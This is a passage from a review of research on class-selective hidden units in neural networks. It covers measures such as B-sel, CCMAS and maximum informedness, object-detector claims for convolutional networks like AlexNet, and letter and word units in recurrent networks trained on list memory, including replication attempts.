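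This argument has two weaknesses. First, the expected loss is a fifth under either scheme, so a single local unit is safer only if losing a fifth of a distributed pattern is enough to cause an error, and advocates of distributed codes usually argue that it isn't. Second, the example uses a rate of 20 per cent, the only rate at which local codes became less common.

Even with duplicate local codes, the explanation doesn't hold at the highest dropout rate, 90 per cent. Networks trained at that rate had a mean of 73.8 local codes, or about seven per class. If units drop out independently, all seven will be dropped in .9⁷, or 48 per cent, of training steps. At 20 per cent dropout, even if a class had only two units, both would be dropped in only 4 per cent of steps. The networks with the most local codes were therefore the least able to depend on them. At least one network trained with 90 per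 cent dropout learned the task without any local codes.

A more plausible reason for the increase is that when dropout removes nine in ten hidden units, the output layer cannot rely on any particular combination of them, so training would favour units that are informative on their own. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain the dip at 20 per cent either. Dropout also shrinks the network in use at each step, and Gale and colleagues had already found that the size of the hidden layer changes the count.

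### Irises, digits and clothes

Martin trained networks on three datasets that were not designed to produce selective units. Iris has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST of similar images showing ten types of clothing. The networks had either one hidden layer of sigmoid units or one or four hidden layers of ReLU units, with 20 to 400 hidden units in total. Of the 108 networks, 78 correctly classified at least some inputs from every class. In those 78, he measured all 9,547 hidden units that responded to any input, using only the inputs that each network classified correctly.

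| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy | B-sel | CCMAS | Precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 36 | .98 | .27 | .76 | .98 | .96 |
| MNIST | 28 | .86 | .01 | .81 | .78 | .68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14 | .77 | .01 | .70 | .72 | .59 |

B-sel was zero for 70 per cent of the units, and almost all the others were in Iris networks, where 2,800 of 4,194 units (67 per cent) completely separated one species from the other two. Only six of 3,529 units completely separated one digit from the rest, and only six of 1,824 separated one type of clothing. The median B-sel in the Iris networks was .07, so more than half of their units would have met Gale and colleagues' criterion of .05.

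Irises are an unusually easy case because the petals of one species, *Iris setosa*, are so much shorter than those of the others that petal length alone separates it. A hidden unit can become perfectly selective for setosa by passing that measurement on, much as Berkeley's unit 8 could by responding to two input bits. Handwritten digits are harder, since no single pixel identifies a 7.

The digit networks look more selective than the Iris networks by CCMAS, contrary to the other three measures. Silent units explain much of this discrepancy, as a fifth of all the units had zero activation for more than 90 per cent of inputs. One unit in a digit network was active for only one image, so its CCMAS and precision were both 1.0, but its maximum informedness was below .01.

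Maximum informedness is a better measure for these datasets, and its averages of .68 and .59 suggest that the units do prefer one class, but far from exclusively. Even at .68, most of the images that activate a unit above its threshold can come from other classes.

These figures cover only on-selectivity, so they exclude the most selective unit Martin found, a sigmoid unit in a clothing network. It was silent for every item in one class and fully active for every item in the other nine, which gave it an off-selectivity of 1.0 by B-sel.

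Martin also compared network designs and found that all four measures were higher on average for one-layer ReLU networks than for one-layer sigmoid networks. B-sel, for example, was .21 against .11, and maximum informedness was .82 against .77. But the two groups contain different mixes of datasets. All 36 Iris networks learned their task, while only 42 of the other 72 did, and the failures were spread unevenly across designs. Iris networks therefore make up 12 of the 19 ReLU networks in the comparison and 12 of the 32 sigmoid networks. If every network had scored the average for its dataset, that imbalance would have produced about two thirds of the difference in B-sel and all of the difference in maximum informedness. The difference in CCMAS (.91 against .64) is too large to explain this way, but CCMAS exaggerates the selectivity of units that are mostly silent, as ReLU units often are.

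The same imbalance affects the comparison of network sizes. Average maximum informedness fell from .90 in networks with 20 hidden units to .72 in those with 400. However, Iris networks make up nine of the 14 smallest networks and only nine of the 23 largest.

Comparing layers within the same networks largely avoids this problem. In the four-layer networks, mean B-sel rose from .03 in the first hidden layer to .10 in the last, and maximum informedness rose from .64 to .74. The other two measures were also higher in the last hidden layer than in the first. Gale and colleagues had predicted from their output-coding result that local codes would be very unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep network with a one-hot output. Contrary to this, all of Martin's networks had one-hot outputs, and their last hidden layer was the most selective. He trained none with distributed outputs, so he could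 not check whether those would have raised selectivity further. His output layers also used softmax, which rescales the outputs to add up to 1 and which Gale and colleagues had deliberately left out.

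## Do image-classifying convolutional networks contain object detectors?

A hidden unit in a small network can become class-selective by passing on a single input, such as the length of a petal. A unit that detected buses or butterflies in photographs would have to combine information from many pixels, because these objects can appear at any size and in any position. From 2014 onwards, several groups reported finding such object detectors in convolutional networks. Gale and colleagues later argued that these reports were mistaken.

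### Lamps and beds in a scene classifier

ImageNet's labels are names of objects, so finding object units in a network trained on them would not be very surprising. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, therefore compared two networks with the AlexNet design. One was trained to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The Places labels did not identify the objects in each scene.

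The scene network nevertheless relied on objects. The researchers took photographs that it classified correctly and repeatedly deleted the segment that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network got the scene wrong. What remained of the photograph still included the bed in 87 per cent of bedrooms and the bookcase in 96 per cent of bookstores.

To find out what each unit responded to, the researchers ran about 200,000 images through the network and kept those that activated the unit most. They then covered a small patch of each of these images, at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. This showed which region of the image affected its activation. In the last convolutional layer, that region averaged 72 pixels across, although each unit was connected to an area 195 pixels across.

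Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at these regions in 60 images per unit. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to objects and whole scenes. The researchers planted three unrelated images in each set to catch careless workers. In every layer, about 60 per cent of units had a precision above .75. Gale and colleagues give the example of a unit in the last convolutional layer that reached .84 for lamps. Early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, while later layers had more for objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network.

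Often, several units detected the same object. The scene network's last convolutional layer had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, with each lamp unit detecting a particular type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs. In the scene network, the number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (.84) than with how often it appeared (.54). However, 115 of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer did not detect objects.

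These precision scores are probably too high. The workers chose the theme after seeing the images, and a broad name such as "building" covers more of them than "church" would. The scores also cover only the top 0.03 per cent of the 200,000 images.

### Matching units to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling in *Network Dissection* (2017), using intersection over union, the overlap score defined earlier. Their image collection, Broden, merges several existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions in the collection. They then enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold. They calculated the marked area's overlap with each concept over all images with labels of the relevant type, such as colours or objects, and gave the unit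 the label with the highest score, provided that score was above 0.04.

This procedure puts an upper limit on the score, because the marked area is always about .5 per cent of the total. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, even a unit that responds only inside it can overlap with at most a tenth of it, so the score cannot exceed .10. If a concept covers more than about 12.5 per cent, the score cannot reach .04. A low score therefore does not always mean that a unit is a poor detector, and scores for large and small concepts are not comparable.

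Like precision, the labels depend on the strongest activations. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried other levels besides this strict one. One unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the strict level, but at a looser level the best match for both was the colour brown. They present the strict level as revealing fine-grained selectivity. The result also suggests that both units respond to brown things in general, and most strongly to those of a particular kind.

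In the longer paper, human raters checked descriptions of units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, they saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection. The table covers the units for which raters had accepted a human description, grouped by type of concept.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene | Human label accepted | Automatic label accepted |
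|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 91% | 71% |

Object units make up 2 per cent of the first layer and 45 per cent of the last, which agrees with the earlier finding that features become more complex with depth. The automatic labels are less reliable than the human ones, especially in early layers. Two first-layer units count as object units, although filters in that layer cover only 11 by 11 pixels, and raters rejected the automatic labels for both. In the last layer, raters accepted the automatic labels for three quarters of the object units.

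Bau and colleagues also compared network designs by how many different concepts the units in the last convolutional layer matched. ResNet, which is much deeper than AlexNet, matched the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The longer paper adds DenseNet in second place and reports that the best bus and airplane units in ResNet and DenseNet had overlap scores above .25. It also acknowledges that the count may favour large networks. VGG matched the most concepts relative to the number of units in the layer.

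Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the method with a larger set of concepts. They replaced human annotators with a separate network that outlines objects, although its object outlines had an average overlap score of only .234. They applied the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that had been trained on 365 types of scene. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 types of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. Units two layers earlier matched the most parts, 25, but only 28 types of object.

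A test of unit 150 provides better evidence than the overlap scores do. The unit matched airplanes with a score of only .09. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes, and these scenes do not always contain one. The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, on which the network had not been trained, using a single threshold to separate airliners and warplanes from all other classes. The average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate was 85.6 per cent, equivalent to an informedness of .71. Unlike precision, this average accounts for the airplanes that the unit misses.

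### Clocks, curves and dog heads

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, measured selectivity for output classes in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers that had learned to classify ImageNet. For each unit they took up to 100 image patches, all with an activation of at least 70 per cent of the unit's maximum, and weighted each patch by its activation. They then found M, the smallest number of classes that together make up a fixed share of the weighted total. With N patches, the index is:

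Class selectivity index = (N − M) / (N − 1)

The index is 1 if a single class is enough and 0 if M equals the number of patches. Rafegas and colleagues found highly selective units long before the fully connected layers, including one for digital clocks in the second layer, one for cardoons (a relative of the artichoke) in the third and one for ladybirds in the fifth.

A unit can easily score high on this index. With 100 patches, a unit that needs ten classes to make up the required share still scores 90/99, or .91. The clock unit receives input from only 27 by 27 pixels, so it probably responds to something like the bars of a glowing digit, a feature that occurs mostly in one class. Rafegas and colleagues suggest that units with a high index fit a localist code, but the index, like precision, does not count the clocks that fail to activate the unit.

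*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and used the weights between units as evidence. One family of units in an early layer responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. The researchers generated images to maximise each unit's activation, examined photographs that activated it strongly or moderately, and tested it on artificial curves. As they rotated an image, one unit's response faded and that of the unit for the next orientation grew.

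They also traced the incoming weights back to units for lines and simpler curves, and the outgoing weights forward to units for circles and spirals. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their account of how the units work, and it behaved much like the original. *Curve Detectors*, a later article on the same units, analyzes images at different levels of activation and concludes that the units have no meaningful second function and that any other use would have to be rare. This is stronger support than looking only at the images that activate a unit most.

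Besides units that respond to curves, the network has one that responds to an object, a dog's head, seen from any angle. Olah and colleagues describe how this unit combines input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The generated images and photographs support their interpretation, but they don't show how often the unit fails to respond to a dog.

Other units cannot be described by a single feature. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images generated for it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so it does not seem to respond to a feature that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and consider them a major challenge. After thousands of hours of study, they still believe that a typical unit, or failing that some combination of units, can be understood, though this is an expert judgement rather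 than a count.

Selective units also appear in CNNs for text. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na et al., 2019) examined the sentences that most activated each unit in networks that read one character at a time. Some units responded to particular words, phrases or parts of words, and others to groups of expressions with a similar meaning or grammatical role. Na and colleagues did not expect to find a unit for every word or phrase, because a corpus contains far more of them than a layer has units.

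### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues examined each unit's whole range of activations, not just the inputs that activated it most strongly. They recorded AlexNet's responses to correctly classified photographs and analysed 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7).

The results depended heavily on the measure. In fc7, 1,487 units, or two thirds of those analysed, had a CCMAS above .9, but only 14 had a precision above .9. No unit in any of the three layers completely separated one class from the rest. The highest recall at perfect precision was .08, for unit fc7.255. This unit had a precision of .97 for monarch butterflies and a CCMAS of .90, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92 per cent of the monarch photographs did.

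The measures also differed on which units were selective. Maximum informedness correlated only .15 with precision and .14 with CCMAS. Of the 100 images that most activated the fc6 unit with the highest CCMAS (.93), just one belonged to the relevant class. The average fc6 unit had a CCMAS of .844 for its best class and .821 for its second best, so the unit with nearly equal scores for maypoles and chainsaws was not unusual.

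Gale and colleagues discuss unit fc6.1199 in most detail. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of .98, which would make it a monarch detector by Zhou's criterion. Its CCMAS of .92 means that its mean activation was about 24 times as high for monarchs as for other images. But activations for the 1,241 monarch images ranged from 0 to 95, the unit's maximum, with a mean of 39.2, and 72 of the images (5.8 per cent) did not activate the unit at all.

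Gale and colleagues add that only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs were above the threshold for the top 60 images, a hit rate of .05. Even a unit that separated monarchs perfectly would have a hit rate of .05 at that threshold, because only 60 images can be in the top 60, so the low rate is not evidence against the unit. Maximum informedness, which was .82, is a fairer measure because it uses the unit's best threshold. About 94 per cent of monarchs activated the unit to some extent, compared with roughly 17 per cent of all other images.

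### Rare classes and false alarms

The most selective unit by maximum informedness scored .91, again for monarchs. According to Gale and colleagues, over 99 per cent of the images that activated it above its best threshold were not of monarchs, and the share of images from the wrong class was at least 96 per cent for every unit. They conclude that the units are poor detectors.

Most of these false alarms occur because monarchs are rare, making up about one image in 580. An informedness of .91 allows at most 9 per cent of other images to be above the threshold, and only if every monarch is too. In that case, the unit would produce 1,241 hits and about 64,800 false alarms, so 98.1 per cent of the images above the threshold would show something else. At the same informedness, a lower hit rate would make that share smaller.

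The reported share of over 99 per cent is therefore too high, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains it. Treating all 1,000 classes as equally common would raise the limit only to 98.9 per cent. Gale and colleagues also report over 99 per cent for fc6.1199, where the limit is about 98.7 per cent, given that 72 monarchs did not activate the unit. For the best unit, the correction reduces the number of false alarms per hit from at least 99 to at most 52. That is still many, but with equal numbers of monarchs and other images in the test, at least 92 per cent of the images above the same threshold would have been monarchs.

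A network can still use such a unit by combining it with others. In the worst case above, a monarch is about 11 times as likely as another image to exceed the threshold, but the odds against a monarch start at 580 to 1, so an image that exceeds the threshold is still probably not a monarch. If three units had the same rates and made independent errors, an image that exceeded all three thresholds would have its odds of being a monarch multiplied by about 1,370, making it more likely than not to be one. Real units probably share many of their errors, so the network would need more of them.

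Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They consider it reasonable to require that, at some threshold, a unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Even a unit that responded to every monarch would have to reject over 99.8 per cent of all other photographs to meet this standard. AlexNet as a whole only just meets it. Zhou and colleagues (2014) report its accuracy on ImageNet as 57.4 per cent, and each mistake is a miss for one class and a false alarm for another, so on average it has 57 hits for every 43 misses and 43 false alarms. Gale and colleagues made the test easier by leaving out every photograph that the network misclassified. The network therefore makes no mistakes on the remaining photographs, but its hidden units fall far short of that.

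Recall at perfect precision is a harsher test. Gale and colleagues say that their best unit's score of .08 is too low for the term "object detector". But even AlexNet's output unit for goldfinches scored only .084 before normalisation. If a unit trained to pick out goldfinches does not count as a goldfinch detector, the standard is too strict for hidden units.

They conclude, more cautiously, that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes but only weakly correlated with monarchs. It is plausible that the unit responds to features more common in monarchs, but the correlation is weak mainly because monarchs are rare, since the unit's best threshold separates them from other images fairly well.

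### Asking people about generated images

Gale and colleagues also asked volunteers to judge the images that activation maximization produced for 3,299 units. Five or six people viewed each unit's images and named any common object, animal or place they saw. The last two columns of the table cover only the units for which at least 80 per cent of volunteers reported seeing one.

| Layer | Units | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Volunteers' names agreed | Name matched the most activating image |
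|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% |
| Output | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% |

People consistently saw an object for only about 11 of the 256 units in conv5, or 4.3 per cent. But the test can miss class-specific units, since about 40 per cent of the output units failed it even though training had made each of them specific to one class. If the test missed the same proportion of object units in conv5, the true share there would be about 7 per cent.

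That is still far below the 45 per cent of units that raters and Network Dissection identified as object units in the same layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. The training data differed, and scene-trained networks do tend to have more object units, but differences in procedure probably account for much of the gap. The earlier raters saw patches of real photographs and judged whether an existing phrase described them. Gale and colleagues' volunteers had to recognise an object in artificial pictures and were told to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture.

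Even when people agreed on what a hidden unit's generated images showed, those images poorly predicted which photographs activated the unit. For conv5 and fc6, the name volunteers gave matched the most activating photograph only about a quarter to a third of the time. Activation maximization is therefore weak evidence that these units are object detectors.

### Concepts that are not output classes

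Some of these mismatches may occur because the unit's concept is not an ImageNet class. All the volunteers agreed that the pictures for unit conv5.183 showed dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with its highest CCMAS was "monitor". ImageNet divides dogs by breed, so a unit that responded equally to every dog and to nothing else would have low precision for any one breed and very low recall at perfect precision.

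The same concern applies to Gale and colleagues' test of Network Dissection. They ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the school bus, trolleybus and minibus classes, through the networks. For each unit that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", they counted how many of the 100 photographs with the highest activations came from those classes.

| Network and training data | Units labelled "bus" | Overlap scores | Highest precision for buses | Units with no bus in their four example pictures |
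|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places | 7 | .04–.15 | .53 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 17 | .04–.17 | .41 | 10 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | .04–.11 | .58 | 7 |

None of the 49 units reached Zhou's threshold of .75, but the best ones were clearly sensitive to buses, since a random set of 100 photographs would contain any buses less than a third of the time. One VGG-16 unit had a mean activation of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else. But at least seven units in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, including the one with the highest overlap score, had no buses in their top 100 photographs.

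For 20 of the 49 units, none of the four example pictures on the Network Dissection website contained a bus (last column of the table), so a threshold of .04 is too low to identify detectors. This finding also answers much of the objection that class labels are the wrong test because ImageNet gives each photograph only one, so that a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if a bus fills half of it. A unit labelled for a concept can also pass a test based on classes: unit 150 in VGG-16 separated airplanes from other photographs reasonably well on ImageNet's own labels.

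Polysemantic units are a problem for both kinds of label. Unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so as a detector of either it would produce false alarms for the other. One response has been to look beyond individual neurons and filters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number computed from the input, which includes a neuron or filter, a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (an additional network that breaks a layer's activations into more interpretable parts). By that definition, a layer could contain a bus detector even if none of its filters is one. A combination chosen for the purpose might reveal it, but a random one is unlikely to. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found that random combinations matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original units.

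## Do recurrent networks trained on memory tasks devote units to single words or letters?

Bowers's group reported units in recurrent networks that were selective for single words or letters. Gale and colleagues found no unit in AlexNet even remotely as selective. AlexNet classifies one photograph at a time, whereas the recurrent networks had to hold several words in memory at once. Bowers's group argued that this requirement pushes a network to learn dedicated units.

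### The superposition catastrophe

In the early 1960s, Frank Rosenblatt described a network with four hidden units. One is active for a triangle, one for a square, one for any shape in the upper half of the visual field and one for any shape in the lower half. Together they can represent a single shape and its position. If a triangle appears at the top and a square at the bottom, all four units are active, but they would also all be active if the two shapes changed places. This ambiguity is the superposition catastrophe, which arises when a network activates several distributed patterns over the same units at the same time. (Feature superposition, the subject of the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), is a different idea, the storage of more features than a layer has units.)

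Four dedicated units, one for each combination of shape and position, would remove the ambiguity. A triangle above a square would activate two of them, and a square above a triangle would activate the other two. Each of Rosenblatt's original units is perfectly selective for one feature, but the network still fails because no unit is dedicated to a combination the network has to recognise.

Distributed patterns can sometimes represent several items at once, because a network with a fixed vocabulary only has to consider the patterns it uses. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, argues that a blend of two overlapping patterns is ambiguous because infinitely many other pairs of patterns have the same sum, but that matters only if any pattern could stand for an item. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations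 in neural networks* (2017) reports that networks that add up random distributed patterns can store about half a bit per neuron in a recoverable form. At that rate, 200 units could hold about 100 bits, and specifying which seven of 300 words were in a list takes only about 45. This suggests that a distributed solution is possible, though training might not find it.

### Word units and letter units

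In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and two colleagues examined which representations networks learn through training. According to Martin's account, each network had a single hidden layer of 200 sigmoid recurrent units. It read a list of words one at a time and then had to activate the output units for all of them at once, in no particular order. Every word had three letters (a consonant, a vowel and a consonant), with ten options for each position, so 1,000 words were possible. Some networks learned a vocabulary of 30 words and others learned 300. Each network was trained only on lists of a single length (one, three, five or seven words).

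With the small vocabulary, every network reached 100 per cent accuracy. Units with a B-sel above .5 for a single word, on or off, were more common with longer lists and with more overlap between the words' input patterns. In the hardest condition, seven-word lists with overlapping inputs, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a dedicated unit.

The large vocabulary had more words than the network had hidden units, so the network could not have one unit per word. The researchers found no word units with this vocabulary but did find letter units, including one that scored .8 for "n". Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on three-word lists had six on average, and those trained on five-word or seven-word lists had 28. The researchers concluded that the number of localist codes rises with the degree of superposition.

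Accuracy on the large vocabulary fell from 100 per cent for single words to 95, 80 and about 20 per cent as the lists grew. The networks that failed on about four out of five seven-word lists had as many letter units as those that got most five-word lists right, so letter units were not sufficient for the task.

This is understandable, because units that only signal which letters are present recreate Rosenblatt's problem. Suppose a list contains three words with nine different letters. Those letters can form 36 lists of three words, ignoring order. If the vocabulary is a random 300 of the 1,000 possible words, an average of one or two of the other 35 lists will also contain only vocabulary words. Networks that recalled 95 per cent of three-word lists must have stored something about which letters belonged together, and the letter units do not explain how.

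### Recalling new words in order

In the 2015 paper that described the "k" unit, Bowers and colleagues also trained similar networks on a harder task to test whether dedicated units help a network generalize. The networks were given lists of up to nine words and had to reproduce them in order. Each letter had its own input unit and its own output unit, so a network could in principle produce a word it had never seen. Training stopped when the network recalled six familiar words correctly half the time, which took 3 million trials with a vocabulary of 30 words and 15 million with 300.

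The network trained on 300 words recalled new words almost as well as familiar ones, while the network trained on 30 words failed almost completely on new words. Only the 300-word network had letter units, and its 33 selective units covered 23 of the 30 letters. Five more runs of each condition gave the same pattern, with an average of 23.8 selective codes at a threshold of .1 and 12.4 at .5. All of these codes came from lists drawn from the large vocabulary.

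The small vocabulary alone did not cause the failure, since a network that Bowers and colleagues trained on the same 30 words one at a time correctly reproduced 81 per cent of new words. They suggest that a network holding several words from a small vocabulary resolves ambiguous blends by favouring familiar words, which stops it from producing new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar lists fit each blend for this bias to work. The network then learns letter units and can recall new words because they consist of the same letters.

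To test this account, they reran three earlier models of memory for lists. One had learned 25 letters, each a random pattern over several input units. It could not recall new letters, and none of its units scored above .5. The other two could recall new syllables and had 18 and 12 units above .5. These results matched the predictions, but the two models had also learned much larger vocabularies, of 999 and 500 syllables. The comparison therefore cannot show whether letter units helped the models generalize or whether a large vocabulary produced both the units and the generalization.

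The study also provides evidence that neither ability alone requires selective units. The network trained on lists from the small vocabulary reached the required accuracy without selective units. A network that learned the large vocabulary one word at a time also did, and it reproduced every new word. Selective units appeared only when a network had to do both. The small-vocabulary result differs from the 2014 study, in which lists from a small vocabulary produced many word units. This may be because the 2014 networks had an output unit for every word, whereas the 2015 networks had output units for letters.

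Bowers and colleagues considered whether difficult training, rather than superposition, had produced the letter units. They trained networks with as few as ten hidden units on single words and again found no units above .5. But the networks with 50 or 100 hidden units needed at most 200,000 trials. Only the ten-unit network needed about as much training as the list-learning network, 10 million trials, and it had too few hidden units to give each of the 30 letters its own. Difficulty therefore remains a possible explanation.

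### Removing the letter units

If a unit is dedicated to one letter, removing it should cause errors only on words containing that letter. Bowers and colleagues removed each of the 33 selective units separately and tested the network on all 1,000 words, one at a time. When they removed one of the 29 units that were more active for their letter, the network failed on an average of 25 per cent of the words containing that letter and on 1 per cent or fewer of the others.

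Only one of the 29 units, unit 152, behaved exactly as a dedicated unit should. It had a selectivity of .42 for "i", and without it the network failed on every word with an "i" and almost no others. Removing unit 155, which had a nearly perfect selectivity of .99 for the same letter, had no effect.

Across the published results for this network, removing the units that looked most like dedicated letter detectors generally did the least damage. Removing one of the 15 units with a selectivity below .5 caused an average of 33 per cent of the words containing its letter to fail. The average was 27 per cent for the eight units between .5 and .74, and 3 per cent for the six at .75 or above.

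Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network survived the loss of unit 155 because unit 152 also coded for "i". However, unit 155 did not compensate for the loss of unit 152. Removing the only selective unit for each of the letters "j", "n", "x" and "z" had no effect, and for "x" the researchers accept that the network had probably also learned a distributed code. Martin goes further and argues that we should expect partial failures if the selective units were simply part of a distributed representation of each letter.

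The results for the four off units are harder to interpret. Removing unit 122, which was less active for "o" than for any other letter, made the network fail on every word without an "o". Removing unit 92 had the same effect on 97 per cent of words without a "v", while removing the other two had little effect. Bowers and colleagues based their "anything-but" interpretation on these results. However, removing a unit sets its output to zero, and unit 122's output may have been close to zero for words with an "o", so the network could have treated every word as if it contained an "o". That would happen whether the unit represented all the other letters or signalled "o" by being inactive.

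The lesion experiment has two gaps. The paper gives no results for removing any of the 167 unselective units, so some of them may have been just as important for particular letters. The researchers also tested the damaged network only on single words, although the letter units were supposed to help it hold several words at once. A unit that made no difference to single words might still have mattered for lists.

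### Martin's attempt to replicate the results

Martin repeated the 2014 free-recall task with the same two vocabulary sizes and four list lengths, and with overlapping inputs. He trained five networks in each of the eight conditions, or 40 per experiment, and recorded their units at every position in the list. The original study had recorded responses only to single words, which is equivalent to recording only at the first position.

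His first experiment used modern software and Adam, a widely used training rule that automatically adjusts the size of each weight's updates. His second was closer to the original, with random starting weights as large as the original's and updates after every list. In the third, he replaced the simple recurrent units with long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have gates that control what each unit stores, forgets and outputs. In the fourth, he measured 72 untrained networks with simple recurrent units.

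| Experiment | Seven-word lists correct (300-word vocabulary) | Highest B-sel for a word | Highest B-sel for a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple units, small initial weights | 29% | .26 | .17 |
| 2. Simple units, large initial weights | 36% | .47 | .41 |
| 3. LSTM units | 98% | .10 | .04 |
| 4. Untrained simple units | not applicable | .50 | .34 |

None of the 120 trained networks had a unit above .5, although the networks with simple units recalled the longest lists at least as well as the 2014 networks. The highest score for a word, .498, came from an untrained network. The effect of vocabulary also differed. Martin lowered the thresholds to .1 for words and anything above zero for letters, but still found almost no letter units in networks trained on the large vocabulary. The 2014 study had found up to 28 in such networks at the much stricter threshold.

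The LSTM results are the strongest evidence that a network can avoid the superposition catastrophe without dedicated units. These networks recalled 98 per cent of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, and none of their units met even the lower thresholds for that vocabulary. However, Martin measured only each unit's output. An LSTM unit also has an internal memory cell, and its output gate can block the cell's contents from reaching the output, so Martin may have missed some selective storage.

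Learning seems to have had little to do with most of the selective units Martin counted at the lower thresholds. With large initial weights, trained networks had an average of 22.2 word units and 13.4 letter units, compared with 20.5 and 12.5 in untrained networks. Many units in the untrained networks were even selective for the same word or letter at every position in the list.

Untrained networks of 200 units had between 22 and 30 letter units with the small vocabulary, far more than Martin had expected. Each letter occurs in three words of that vocabulary, and he put the probability that those three words would be the most active or the least active at .00049 per unit, or one unit in every ten networks. But this is the probability for one particular letter. There are 30 letters, so a network should have about three letter units by chance. The rest probably reflect the input code. Words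 that share a letter share at least three of their nine active input units, so even random weights tend to give them similar activations. In the large vocabulary, 30 words would have to be the most active or the least active, which explains why untrained networks have almost no letter units there.

Martin reports no effect of list length in any experiment, but he may have missed one. He seems to have combined the two vocabularies in each test, and their counts differ so much that this could hide a modest trend. In networks trained on the large vocabulary, the average number of word units rose from 0 for one-word lists to 2.9 for seven-word lists in the first experiment, and from 1.4 to 8.0 in the second. Untrained networks with the same initial weights showed no comparable increase. This is weak evidence because there were only five networks per condition, and it concerns slightly selective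 word units rather than the strongly selective letter units of 2014.

### Why the results might differ

The 2014 networks were trained in LENS, an older simulation program, using its own training rule, "Doug's Momentum". Ivan Vankov, who had run the original simulations, told Martin that the findings might depend on this rule and on the initial weights. Martin could not check this because none of the networks he trained with Doug's Momentum learned the task. Networks whose hidden activations started each list at .5, as in the original, did not learn it properly either. His version therefore still lacked some part of the original procedure.

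Doug's Momentum is unlikely to be essential for letter units in general. The 2015 networks, trained without any momentum, developed letter units in every run that combined lists with the large vocabulary. However, their task may have favoured such units because each letter had its own input unit and output unit. In the 2014 condition that Martin copied, each letter was a pattern over three input units, and the output units represented whole words.

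Large initial weights explain part of the difference. They raised the highest selectivity in Martin's trained networks from .26 to .47, and they can bring an untrained unit almost to the threshold. But they don't explain why the 2014 networks had more selective units when the lists were longer. According to Martin, networks trained on one-word lists in that study typically had fewer than one selective unit each, although they presumably started from equally large weights. Large weights also don't explain the letter units in the large vocabulary, since his untrained networks with large weights had none there.

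Recording only at the first position does not explain the difference in numbers, because Martin's networks had about as many selective units at the first position as at later ones. But it does affect how the units can be described, because in his first experiment only about a third of the units selective at the first position stayed selective for the same word or letter throughout the list. Some of the 2014 "detectors" may likewise have responded to "n" in the first word and to something else later.

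### Later work on how recurrent networks store sequences

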